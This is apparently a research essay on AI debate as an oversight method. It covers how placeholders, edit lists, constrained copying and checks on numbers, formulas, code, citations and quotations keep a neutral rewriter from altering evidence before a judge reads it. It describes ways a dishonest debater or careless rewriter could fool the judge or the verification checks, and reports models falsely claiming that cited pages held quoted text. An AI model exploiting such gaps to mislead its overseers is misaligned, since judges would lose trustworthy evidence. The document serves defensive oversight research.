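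These results probably overstate how well the method would work for rewriting. Beskorovainyi did not count omitted placeholders as failures because a summary can leave things out, but losing a figure damages an argument. In a separate test on Russian documents, with another tool's placeholders and instructions, one model used no placeholders in 25 of 40 answers. All the documents were synthetic, Beskorovainyi developed the main program under test, and larger models may behave differently.

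When a placeholder comes back altered, the program can guess which original it matches or reject it. In one of Beskorovainyi's tests, a model left the closing slash out of 29 placeholders in a single answer. A strict program restored none of them, while a tolerant one restored all 29. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a strict system that restores a placeholder only if its identifier matches a stored entry and further checks succeed. Strictness seems better for debate, because the program can request another rewrite after a rejection, while a wrong guess could show the judge the wrong number.

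### The right numbers in the wrong places

A placeholder count can miss a swap, just as a comparison of numbers can. Suppose a debater writes "the infection rate fell from [N1] to [N2]", with 2% and 1% stored, and the rewriter returns "fell from [N2] to [N1]". Both placeholders occur exactly once, so the check succeeds, and the judge reads that the rate fell from 1% to 2%. A careful judge would notice that. The same error in the drug argument is harder to spot:

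> Among patients who completed the course, 20 of 2,000 untreated and 40 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009).

If values return to the wrong places, a drug can wrongly appear to double infections. Beskorovainyi acknowledges that the placeholder test did not check for this error. An early version of the program gave the same placeholder to people who shared a surname, so a contract between a landlord and a tenant could come back with the wrong person named. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than failing to hide a name, because a user is unlikely to notice.

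Requiring the placeholders to stay in their original order would catch this swap, but it would also reject a correct rewrite that mentions the treated patients first. And it would miss "[N1] treated and [N2] untreated patients", where the placeholders stay in order but "treated" and "untreated" change places.

A better check would tie each placeholder to its role in the sentence. One model, which sees only the original argument, fills in a short form for each placeholder, recording what it measures, for which group and at what time, or who is being quoted. In a separate session, a model that sees only the rewrite fills in the same form. If both have to choose from a fixed list of groups and measures, a program can compare the answers directly. In the faulty rewrite above, the forms would disagree:

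| Placeholder | Role in the original | Role in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| [N1] | infections, untreated group | infections, treated group |
| [N2] | infections, treated group | infections, untreated group |
| [N3] | p-value for the difference | p-value for the difference |

Nobody appears to have tested such a check on debate arguments, so its error rate is unknown. It can fail if both models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. It also covers only the details that have entries on the form. If the form has no entry for which patients the count includes, the rewriter could drop "among patients who completed the course" and every role would still match. The check would also miss a change from "suggests" to "proves", since the numbers would keep their roles. And it cannot protect "halved" or "one in fifty" if the program never replaced them with placeholders.

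### Edit lists, constrained copying and pointers

Instead of writing out a whole new argument, the rewriter could return a list of edits to the prose. For the drug argument, the list might begin like this:

- Replace "The evidence that this drug prevents infection is simply overwhelming" with "The argument is that the drug prevents infection".
- Replace "That is a reduction of" with "The reduction is".
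- Replace "leaves no room for doubt:" with "contains the line".

A program applies the edits and rejects any that touch an exempted span. Everything outside the edits stays the same, so the rewriter cannot lose a figure or swap two of them by accident. It could still change "untreated" to "treated" beside a number, but a program could display each edit for review. However, much of the debater's style may remain, including the order of the claims and the length of the argument. Removing all of it would require edits to nearly every sentence, which would shrink the advantage over a full rewrite. No published experiment appears to show how far a short list of edits can neutralise an argument.

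Another option is to let the rewriter copy exact content but make copying errors impossible. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, did this with GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind. GopherCite writes each answer in a fixed format, with a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document. While it writes the quotation, the system allows only text that matches the document exactly. Without this constraint, the largest model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after brief training. The add-on that Zhang and colleagues tested on open models makes the correct token more likely but still allows others.

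Constrained copying could limit the rewriter to text from the debater's argument. The constraint would guarantee that "20 of 2,000" appears somewhere in the argument, but not that it belongs in the sentence where the rewriter puts it. The rewriter could also copy only "Infections" from "Infections halved". To prevent that, the system would have to allow only whole stored spans to be copied, which would make constrained copying work much like visible placeholders.

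A model doesn't need to copy values at all if it can write pointers to them. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball match, and asked for a text with references in place of values. For example, the model writes `{{ visitor.city }}`, and a program replaces it with "Portland". The model can still read all the values, unlike a model that works with opaque placeholders.

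Three of the researchers checked 20 match summaries from each model and judged more than 99.5% of the references correct in context. Searching the finished text for matching values and then linking each one to a field was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because many statistics in a match have the same value. The main drawback of the references was that the program could not always resolve them. In the worst setting, 4% of texts had at least one that failed. The match summaries also tended to score slightly worse than ordinary ones on automatic measures of quality, while short biographies mostly did as well or better.

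A debate system could give the rewriter a table of the stored spans under descriptive names, such as `infected_untreated` for "40 of 2,000". The rewriter would then know what each span contains without having to copy it. If the rewriter swapped two names, `infected_untreated` would appear directly before "treated patients", and a simple program could flag the mismatch. The system would request another rewrite if a reference were broken. But a trusted model would have to choose the names, because a debater could use them to persuade the rewriter, just as it used `decisive_proof` to persuade the judge.

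## Testing whether numbers, formulas, code and citations survived

Placeholders miss some exact content and don't protect the words around it, so a debate system also has to compare the rewrite with the original before the judge reads it. That requires deciding what counts as the same.

### Three standards of "unchanged"

The strictest standard is identical characters. A looser one ignores differences that normalisation removes, such as capitals, spaces or punctuation. The loosest accepts anything with an equivalent meaning. In these examples, normalisation removes all three kinds of difference:

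| Original | Rewrite | Same characters | Same after normalisation | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 patients | 2000 patients | no | yes | yes |
| 50% | half | no | no | yes |
| 1.5 mg | 15 mg | no | yes | no |
| `p_value < 0.05` | `0.05 > p_value` | no | no | yes |
| "Infections halved" | "The number of infections fell by 50%" | no | no | yes |

A character comparison rejects harmless changes, such as a missing comma in 2,000, but accepts "40 of 2,000" beside the wrong group of patients, because the characters are intact. Normalisation that removes punctuation also removes decimal points, so it can hide a tenfold error in a dose. A test of meaning accepts the last row, although the new words are not in the trial report.

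Quotations and code need to match the original character for character, or very nearly. Numbers in ordinary prose usually need only keep the same meaning. A citation's punctuation can change as long as the citation still identifies the same document and page. Formulas need an exact match if the rewriter may not change them, and a test of algebraic equivalence if it may rearrange them.

A similar choice arises when programs grade mathematics by comparing a model's answer with a reference answer. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that such programs can reject, including `f(x)=2x` where the reference has a space between the 2 and the x. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three graders built from hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers these graders accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. Rules of this kind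 can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

Huang and colleagues then had a language model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. The combined system recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. However, models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict often accepted empty or garbled text, and were much easier to fool than models that gave only a verdict.

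Strict tests are the better choice in a debate, because a wrongly rejected rewrite can usually just be attempted again, whereas if one is wrongly accepted, the judge reads altered content. Using a more lenient model as the checker would also give debaters something new to manipulate, since they write the text that it reads.

### Numbers

A number in an argument has a value, a unit and something that it measures. A checker should extract all three from both versions, convert the units and then compare, much as DELEGATE-52's recipe parser treats 200 g and 0.2 kg as equal. Suppose the original sentence is "The drug reduced the infection rate by 50%":

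| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| "The relative reduction in the infection rate was 0.5" | Same |
| "The drug cut the infection rate by half" | Same |
| "The drug reduced the infection rate by 0.5%" | Wrong by a factor of 100 |
| "The drug reduced the infection rate by 50 percentage points" | A different quantity |
| "The drug reduced the infection rate to 50%" | A different quantity |

In the invented trial, the 50% reduction was a fall of only one percentage point. A fall of 50 percentage points would require a starting rate of at least 50%. A checker that compares only the values would find 50 in both sentences and accept the change from "50%" to "50 percentage points".

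A 50% change is also a poor choice for testing a checker, because "fell by 50%" and "fell to 50% of its earlier level" mean the same thing. The two wordings differ for 40%, because a rate that falls by 40% ends at 60% of its earlier level.

Rounding requires a separate rule. The trial's p-value is 0.0093 to two significant figures, and a rewriter might turn that into "about 0.01". A checker with a 10% tolerance would accept this difference of 7.5%, but it would also accept 43 infections in place of 40, which is not rounding. A better rule is to round the original to the same number of decimal places as the rewritten number and check that the two match, which accepts 0.01 and rejects 43.

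Even correct rounding can weaken an argument. A p-value rounded to 0.01 could be anything between 0.005 and 0.015, so it no longer supports a claim that p is below 0.01. Since rounding does little to make an argument more neutral, the simplest policy is to forbid it. The checker should also flag any "about" that the rewrite adds or removes, because "about 2,000 patients" is less precise than "2,000 patients".

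### Formulas

If a formula was a stored span, a program only has to compare characters. An algebraic test becomes useful when the rewriter has rearranged a formula. Let *a* be the infection rate among treated patients and *b* the rate among untreated patients. The debater writes the relative reduction as 1 − *a*/*b*, and the rewriter gives it as (*b* − *a*)/*b*. A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates symbols by mathematical rules, can subtract one from the other and simplify:

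1 − *a*/*b* − (*b* − *a*)/*b* = (*b* − *a* − *b* + *a*)/*b* = 0

The two formulas are therefore equivalent whenever *b* is not zero. If the system cannot simplify the difference, it can put numbers into both formulas and compare the results. A checker that tried only the numbers in the argument, however, could accept a wrong formula. With the trial's rates, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.02, the correct formula gives 0.5, but so does *a*/*b*, which measures the share of the risk that remains. With *b* = 0.04, the correct formula gives 0.75 and *a*/*b* gives 0.25.

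Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, used both methods on a reference library maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They translated its formulas for the algebra system Mathematica and confirmed 26% of 4,713 translated cases by simplification. They confirmed another 784 by substituting numbers, bringing the total to 43%.

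The library's editors have checked its formulas over many years, so most of the failures probably don't reflect wrong formulas. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the failed numerical tests mainly to missing conditions and to branch cuts, lines across which a function's value jumps. Some conditions appeared only in the surrounding text, where the program could not use them. For instance, √(*x*²) = *x* needs a condition because it is true for 3 but false for −3. If a debater writes "for positive *x*" in the prose, the checker has to apply that condition when it tests the formula.

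The methods also accepted some wrong translations. In one case, the translator read the function *f* as an ordinary variable, and both methods confirmed the faulty translation. Numerical tests need a tolerance suited to the quantity being compared. The library test ignored differences below 0.001, so it would treat p-values of 0.0093 and 0.01 as equal.

These formulas are much harder than most that a debater would use, but they show why a checker should compare strings before it tries algebra. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that runs a mathematical test only if the strings differ, because parsing the reference answer can alter the expression.

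A language model can handle notation that an algebra system can't, but it makes its own mistakes. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for solution sets that were only partly correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a verifier rejected a valid proof for using closed intervals instead of open ones, although either would work.

None of these tests is enough if the prose changes the meaning of a symbol. Suppose the debater writes:

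> Let *a* be the infection rate among treated patients and *b* the rate among untreated patients. The reduction is 1 − *a*/*b*.

The rewriter leaves the formula alone but shortens the definition:

> The infection rate was *a* without the drug and *b* with it. The reduction is 1 − *a*/*b*.

Now *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01, so the formula gives a reduction of −1, which means that the drug doubled infections. The rewrite passes both the character comparison and the algebraic test because the formula has not changed. If the rewriter drops the definition, or renames the rates *t* and *u* in the prose while the protected formula keeps *a* and *b*, the judge cannot apply the formula.

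Both tests would reject a version that renames symbols consistently, even though the renaming is harmless, because they would treat *a*/*b* and *t*/*u* as different expressions. To match the symbols, a checker needs a list of symbols and definitions from each version. A program can flag any symbol without a definition, and a model can compare the definitions the way it compares the roles of placeholders.

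### Code

Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together. This program adds up weekly infections and prints the total once:

```
total = 0
for count in weekly_infections:
    total = total + count
print(total)
```

If the last line moves four spaces to the right, it becomes part of the loop, and the program prints a running total every week. A comparison that ignores spaces would treat the two programs as identical.

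A syntax tree avoids this mistake. It records how Python parses the code, including which lines are inside the loop, but not comments or the spacing around a sign such as `<`. However, `p_value < 0.05` and `0.05 > p_value` have different trees, even though they give the same answer for any ordinary number.

Running both versions on the same inputs would show that these two comparisons give the same results. However, code can also pass such a test when its behavior has changed. If the rewriter turns `p_value < 0.05` into `p_value <= 0.05`, the results differ only when the p-value is exactly 0.05, so a test that doesn't include that value will miss the change.

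Ordinary test suites miss many such changes. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up Python code without changing what it did, or to return the original if they could not change it safely. They then ran the original and rewritten programs on the same 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing, and counted any difference in output as a failure.

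Between 19% and 35% of the rewritten programs behaved differently from the originals, depending on the model. About 22% of these altered programs still passed the tests that came with the original code. More tests did not help much, as the tests missed about the same share in a dataset with an average of 21 per problem as in one with three. The failure rates matter less here than the weakness of the tests, because the models were mostly small or old, with GPT-4o doing best, and simplifying code is riskier than copying it. The weakness of the tests does not depend on which model rewrote the code.

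Correct code can also fail its tests. *SemaDiff* (2026) notes that restructuring a program can break its tests even when its behaviour stays the same. This could happen if a test calls a function by its old name.

*DIFUZZI* (2026) introduces a public tool that automates differential fuzzing and needs no existing tests. Its developers had earlier used the method to evaluate prose summaries of code, by regenerating code from each summary and comparing it with the original. A debate system could run the same check when a rewriter describes code in words. But agreement on 2,000 inputs doesn't prove that two programs agree on every other input, and no general method can decide whether any given pair of programs is equivalent.

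### When the judge tests the code

Some judges test code themselves, at least by working through it step by step. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for a grid of coloured cells. Debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy in three of five model pairings.

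In those three pairings, the judge did its own checking in 91–100% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed, compared with 31% and 53% in the other two. A language model reviewed the verdicts and no person checked its labels, so the rates are approximate, but the gap is large.

Under the main prompt, the judge was to mark a programming solution wrong only if it had a concrete failing input. One problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program treated a request as impossible only when `s < n`. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, and the judge then found a failing input, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, for which the program built a tree with a total of 5.

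No rewriter took part in these debates, but if one had changed `s < n` to `s <= n`, the program in the judge's copy would have correctly refused the request for *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the input that originally failed. A critic who had offered that input as evidence would have looked mistaken, and the judge might have accepted the program even though it was still wrong for *s* = 4.

A rewriter could also create a fault. In another debate, the judge rejected a correct program because the judge overlooked the line `if prev_node != -1:`, which stops the program from writing to position −1 of a list. If a rewriter had deleted that line, the judge's copy would have had the fault, and even a careful judge would have rejected the correct program. Single digits matter as much in the grid puzzles, where one critic rejected a correct grid after misreading a 6 as a 7. A rewriter that changed the 6 to a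 7 would have made the critic appear right.

Altered code would therefore do the most harm to judges who check it, and in these experiments debate helped only when judges did so. If the rewriter renames `prev_node`, the program may behave exactly as before, but a critic's remark about `prev_node` no longer refers to anything the judge can see. Code in a debate should therefore match the original character for character, even when tests suggest that the two versions are equivalent.

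Asking for a failing input does not always keep a judge accurate. Elasky and colleagues found that one judge sometimes invented failing inputs and made arithmetic errors while working through them. When they removed the failing-input instruction and three others, that judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, while a judge from another model family did worse in both. A debate system could avoid some of these errors by running the debater's original code on every input the participants mention and showing the judge the results.

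### Citations

A citation check tests whether the reference leads to a real document with the stated author, title and date, and whether the cited page contains what the argument attributes to it. A database lookup can do most of the first check. In 2023, for example, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a search would have exposed the problem.

The second part is much harder for language models. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. The easy version cited an unrelated case, the medium version cited another case from the same document, and the hard version kept the case but changed the page number. Each model read the passage and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and decided whether the cited text supported the claim.

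Verma tested 14 model configurations. These are the results for five of them on court opinions:

| Model | Caught, unrelated case | Caught, case from same document | Caught, wrong page | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
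| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models did better on briefs, where they caught 52–83% of the wrong pages. Legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84–88% of the time, so some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim by chance. The models may therefore have missed somewhat fewer errors than the table suggests.

Most of the hard examples contained a verbatim quotation. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A simple text search could have caught those errors. In one case, the passage quoted a court as saying "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page explicitly contained a similar sentence. In about two-thirds of the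 missed errors, GPT-5's explanation included a false claim of this kind.

Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. The instructions made the other models flag more of both too.

False alarms would be a serious problem if rewriters rarely damage citations. If a rewriter changed the page number in 10 of 1,000 citations, GPT-5, at its original rates for court opinions, would catch five or six of the changes and wrongly flag about 115 other citations. A program that compares each page number with the debater's original would catch all ten and flag nothing else.

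That comparison is possible because the system still has the original argument, which Verma's models did not have. It is also the right test, because if a debater cites the wrong page, the rewriter should leave the mistake in place so that the opponent can point it out. A model is needed only when the rewriter changes the claim attached to a citation, for example from "suggests" to "proves". The model should then judge the old and new claims separately against the cited page. If the page supports only the old claim, that indicates the rewriter has overstated the evidence.

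Even then, the model's assurance that a page contains the evidence is not very reliable by itself. A safer design would require the model to copy the words it relies on and have a program search the page for them. The search would catch invented evidence like GPT-5's, but the model would still have to decide whether the words found on the page support the claim.

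## Quote verification in reading-comprehension debates

Debate researchers already use a text search of this kind in their experiments to check whether the words a debater quotes appear in the source. The source is usually a science fiction story of several thousand words from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters write.

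Judges depend on the debaters when the text is fiction, because general knowledge is little help with an invented plot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Researchers also pick questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They set the correct answer against the wrong answer that readers had rated as the best distractor.

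Khan and colleagues give an example in which the narrator, J.F. Corrigan, meets a man called Ildwar Gorb who claims to come from another planet. A debater arguing that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero quotes the narrator's words "I wasn't buying it". The judge cannot look up the scene, so quotations are the judge's only direct evidence about the story. If a program finds those words in the story, the judge knows the debater didn't make them up. For everything else about the scene, the judge has to trust the debater or wait for the opponent to object.

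### Experiments with hidden texts

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two early studies of debate on QuALITY, one with a single turn and one with two turns, using people as both debaters and judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit from longer debates between more practised debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow to show the judge they were word for word, and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story. Since the stories averaged 27,700 characters, the two debaters together could reveal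 at most about 1.8% of a typical story per round.

The judge decided when to stop. Enough rounds would eventually have revealed the whole story, and the judge would no longer have needed the debaters, so Michael and colleagues charged for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability of *p*, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stops immediately with 80% probability on the correct answer scores −0.32. Continuing for one round raises the score to −0.20 if the judge reaches 90%, but lowers it to −0.34 if the judge reaches only 82%. A judge therefore did best by stopping once another round of argument and quotation seemed unlikely to help much.

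Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although a consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn. The debates were shorter and used 61% as much quoted text. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing and deceiving, or that their prompts did not bring out those skills.

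Khan and colleagues found an advantage with models a few months later. Their debaters wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a consultant wrote up to 300. For the main results, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, without access to the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
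|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 54% | 76% |

With only the question and the two answers, Khan's human judges were right 60% of the time and the model judges 48%. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between the two model scores.

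Debate helped much less when Khan and colleagues hid no text. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard test sets, and debate beat the best non-debate method on only one. Claude 2 did no better judging debates between GPT-4 debaters than answering alone.

Two years before Kenton's study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Three sets had a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY; a set about short Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, where the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

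On the sets with hidden texts, every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. All the judges did better still when they could read the text. On the other written questions, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the strongest and weakest judges did worse.

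Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, the model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and judges were more accurate with a lone consultant than with a debate. But when the model's choice was wrong, judges were much better at rejecting it with a debate.

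In a LessWrong forum post summarising the earlier research, Elasky and Nakasako consider debate promising when the judge must rely on quoted evidence, but say that the advantage disappears when the judge can see everything. Their paper with Goyal is a partial exception, since debate helped some judges with code and puzzles that they could examine directly. Much of the evidence for debate still comes from experiments in which a program verified the quotations, so a rewriter that damaged quotations could remove a large part of the benefit.

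### How a quotation gets its label

Khan and colleagues' tool works as follows:

1. The prompt tells each debater to put quotations from the story between `<quote>` and `</quote>`.
2. A program takes the text between the tags, changes it to lower case and strips out the punctuation. It does the same to the story.
3. The program searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it changes the tag to `<v_quote>`, for a verified quote. If not, it changes the tag to `<u_quote>`, for an unverified one.
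5. The judge reads the labelled text, and the debaters see the labels in later rounds. On the human judges' screens, verified quotes are green and unverified ones yellow.

Suppose the trial report from the invented drug argument replaced the story. "Infections halved" would become "infections halved", which occurs in the report, so the program would mark it as verified. "Infections were halved" would fail because of the extra word "were".

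The program never checks words outside the tags. A debater can write that the report found a benefit for every patient, and the program will not label the claim. It also leaves text in ordinary quotation marks unchanged if the text has no tags. Khan and colleagues therefore tell the judge to trust only verified quotes.

That instruction did not work at first. Khan and colleagues tested it on debates about 150 questions, changing only the tags. They either removed the tags or marked one side's verified quotes as unverified. Under the early prompts, the model judge was about equally accurate in every version, so it apparently believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. The researchers then explained the system more explicitly and added advice about it to the judge's reasoning instructions. After that, the judge's accuracy was high when the quotes marked unverified came from the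 side arguing for the wrong answer, and low when they came from the side arguing for the right one.

The quoted words were the same throughout, so with a good prompt, the label alone could change the verdict. An honest debater may therefore lose if a rewriter changes one word of a genuine quotation and the program then marks it as unverified. But if the judge ignores labels, a dishonest debater can invent quotations. Khan and colleagues note that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes even when told not to trust them.

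Partway through the project, 16 of the 21 human judges answered a survey, and 13 of them (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. The survey was small and recorded only what judges believed about their own decisions. The more persuasive model debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, which is consistent with the survey, but they were also better models in other ways.

### Quotations alone, arguments alone, and both

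Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed. They ran debates and consultancies with only quotations, only arguments, or both, using GPT-4 Turbo as expert and judge. Under both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

Their explanation is that an expert defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations. It can describe events that never happened in the story, and the judge can't check. An expert who may only quote has to use the author's words, which usually favour the correct answer. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because people find debates easier to read with arguments and because real uses of language models are more likely to include them.

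Kenton and colleagues interpret the same comparison more sceptically, suggesting that quote verification, not argument, contributed most to the judge's accuracy and that such a tool may be unrealistic for supervising very capable systems. Khan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They expect useful debates to rely on some kind of checkable evidence, but point out that a model may know things it cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify.

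The judge became less accurate when the debaters' own prose was added to their quotations. This is the most relevant finding for neutral rewriting, because a rewriter changes that prose. If its tone and emphasis misled the judge, a plain rewrite should recover some of the lost accuracy.

But leaving out the prose removes false claims as well as persuasive style, and a neutral rewriter has to keep the claims. Suppose a debater quotes "Infections halved" and adds, "This miraculous drug protects everyone who takes it." The rewriter can change this to "The argument is that the drug protects everyone who takes it", but the claim is still false. If judges in Khan's experiment were misled mostly by false claims, rewriting would help very little.

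The judge may also have read more of the story in the quotes-only version, because a debater who writes only quotations has room for more of them. If so, part of the improvement came from the extra evidence rather than from the absence of argument. Khan and colleagues used only a model judge for this comparison, so it doesn't show how well people would judge from quotations alone.

Stories also suit quotations without explanation, because a reader can often understand a line of dialogue without help. A formula or a line of code may mean nothing to a judge until a debater explains it, so in a technical debate, quotations with plain explanations could be better than quotations alone. The quotes-only result is therefore not an upper limit on what a rewriter could achieve.

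One experiment could separate these possibilities. Judges would read the same debates in three versions, with identical quotations in each:

| What the judge reads | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Quotations alone | How far the evidence goes without any argument |
| Quotations with the original arguments | The combined effect of the debaters' claims and style |
| Quotations with neutral rewrites of the arguments | How much of that effect remains without the style |

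If judges did clearly better with the rewrites than with the original arguments, style was probably part of the problem. If they did equally badly with both, the claims themselves were more likely the cause.

A small version would not cost much. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* describes a re-run of Khan's published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and only one version of each argument. The re-run took about four hours and cost about $60. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 40 questions. The experiment would also need newer models, since they may argue better as debaters and be harder to mislead as judges.

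### Matching rules for technical text

For fiction, it makes sense to ignore capitals and punctuation when checking quotations, because a debater may start a quotation mid-sentence, capitalize its first word and leave out a comma without misleading anyone. Some tolerance is also necessary because some accurate excerpts in Kartáč and colleagues' veterinary test differed from their sources only in ellipses or formatting.

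In technical text, the same rule can hide serious changes. Khan and colleagues write that normalisation involves stripping punctuation, but not whether a stripped mark disappears or leaves a space. These examples show both possibilities, assuming that the program ignores extra spaces:

| Source | Quotation | Mark disappears | Mark becomes a space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mg | 15 mg | match | no match |
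| 1.5 mg | 1-5 mg | match | match |
| a change of -0.5 | a change of 0.5 | match | match |
| p < 0.05 | p > 0.05 | match | match |
| (20/2000)/(40/2000) | 20/2000/40/2000 | match | match |
| No, infections halved | No infections halved | match | match |
| 5 MW | 5 mW | match | match |

Replacing marks with spaces would catch the wrong dose in the first row but none of the other changes. The formula with missing brackets, which the careless rewriter produced in the drug argument, would pass under either rule. The last pair matches because lower-casing hides the change from five megawatts to five milliwatts, which is a billion times less.

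The result also depends on which characters the program treats as punctuation. Python's standard list includes the hyphen, the percent sign and the symbols < and >, but not the longer minus sign used in typesetting. A checker based on that list might detect a missing minus sign in one paper but not in another, depending on which character each paper uses.

A plain string search can accept a misquotation even if it keeps every character. Suppose a report says that a drug was "ineffective in adults", and a debater quotes "effective in adults". The search finds the quotation because those characters appear unbroken in the source. Requiring a match to begin and end at a word boundary would prevent this. Numbers need a stricter rule, because many programs treat a decimal point as a boundary and would still find "5 mg" inside "1.5 mg".

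Such cases must be rare in stories, so this casts little doubt on the results from them. For technical sources, a safer rule would ignore only a few listed differences, such as line breaks, curly versus straight quotation marks, and a capital letter on the first word of ordinary prose. Everything inside a number, formula or piece of code would have to match exactly.

The program could also show the judge the source's text instead of the debater's. If it mistakenly matched the debater's "15 mg" to the source's "1.5 mg", the judge would then read "1.5 mg". This departs slightly from pass-through, because the judge no longer sees exactly what the debater typed, but a quote labeled as verified should use the source's wording. The program should extend the match to whole words and numbers, so that if a debater quotes "effective in adults" from a source that says "ineffective in adults", the judge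 sees "ineffective in adults".

### Checking quotations before and after a rewrite

If a system searches for quotations only after the rewrite, it cannot tell the debater's mistakes from the rewriter's. The trial report in the drug example begins "Infections halved among patients who completed the course". A rewriter that is free to edit quotations could make any of these changes:

| Debater's quotation | Rewritten quotation | In the report before rewriting | In the report after rewriting |
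|---|---|---|---|
| "Infections halved" | "The number of infections fell by 50%" | yes | no |
| "Infections were halved" | "Infections halved" | no | yes |
| "Infections halved among patients who completed the course" | "Infections halved" | yes | yes |

A single search after the rewrite would mark the accurate debater's "Infections halved" as unverified. It would also mark the misquoting debater's quotation as verified, because the rewriter happened to correct the mistake when it substituted a plainer verb. Searching both before and after the rewrite would expose these two errors, but not the third, in which the rewriter cuts a quotation short and removes an important condition. To catch that, the program has to compare the rewritten quotation with the debater's original as well as with the report.

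Khan and colleagues' system has a similar problem. When too few of a debater's drafts meet the word limit, the program shortens an overlong one. If the cut falls inside a quotation, the program adds a closing tag so that the remaining part can still go to the checker. The remaining words come from the story, so they can be labelled as verified even though the software chose where the quotation ends. The program marks the argument as shortened, but the verified label doesn't show that the quotation was cut.

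A system that combines verification with neutral rewriting could avoid these problems by working in this order:

1. Delete any verified or unverified labels that the debater typed.
2. Search the source for each quotation and record whether it matches and where.
3. Lock every quotation, including those that failed, behind a placeholder or inside protected tags.
4. Have the rewriter put the surrounding prose into house style.
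5. Restore the locked quotations, compare each with its stored text, and search the source again.
6. Have the program attach the labels.

Quotations that fail verification must also be locked against rewriting, since the rewriter might otherwise correct them and hide the debater's mistake from the opponent. The judge should see the misquotation, labelled as unverified.

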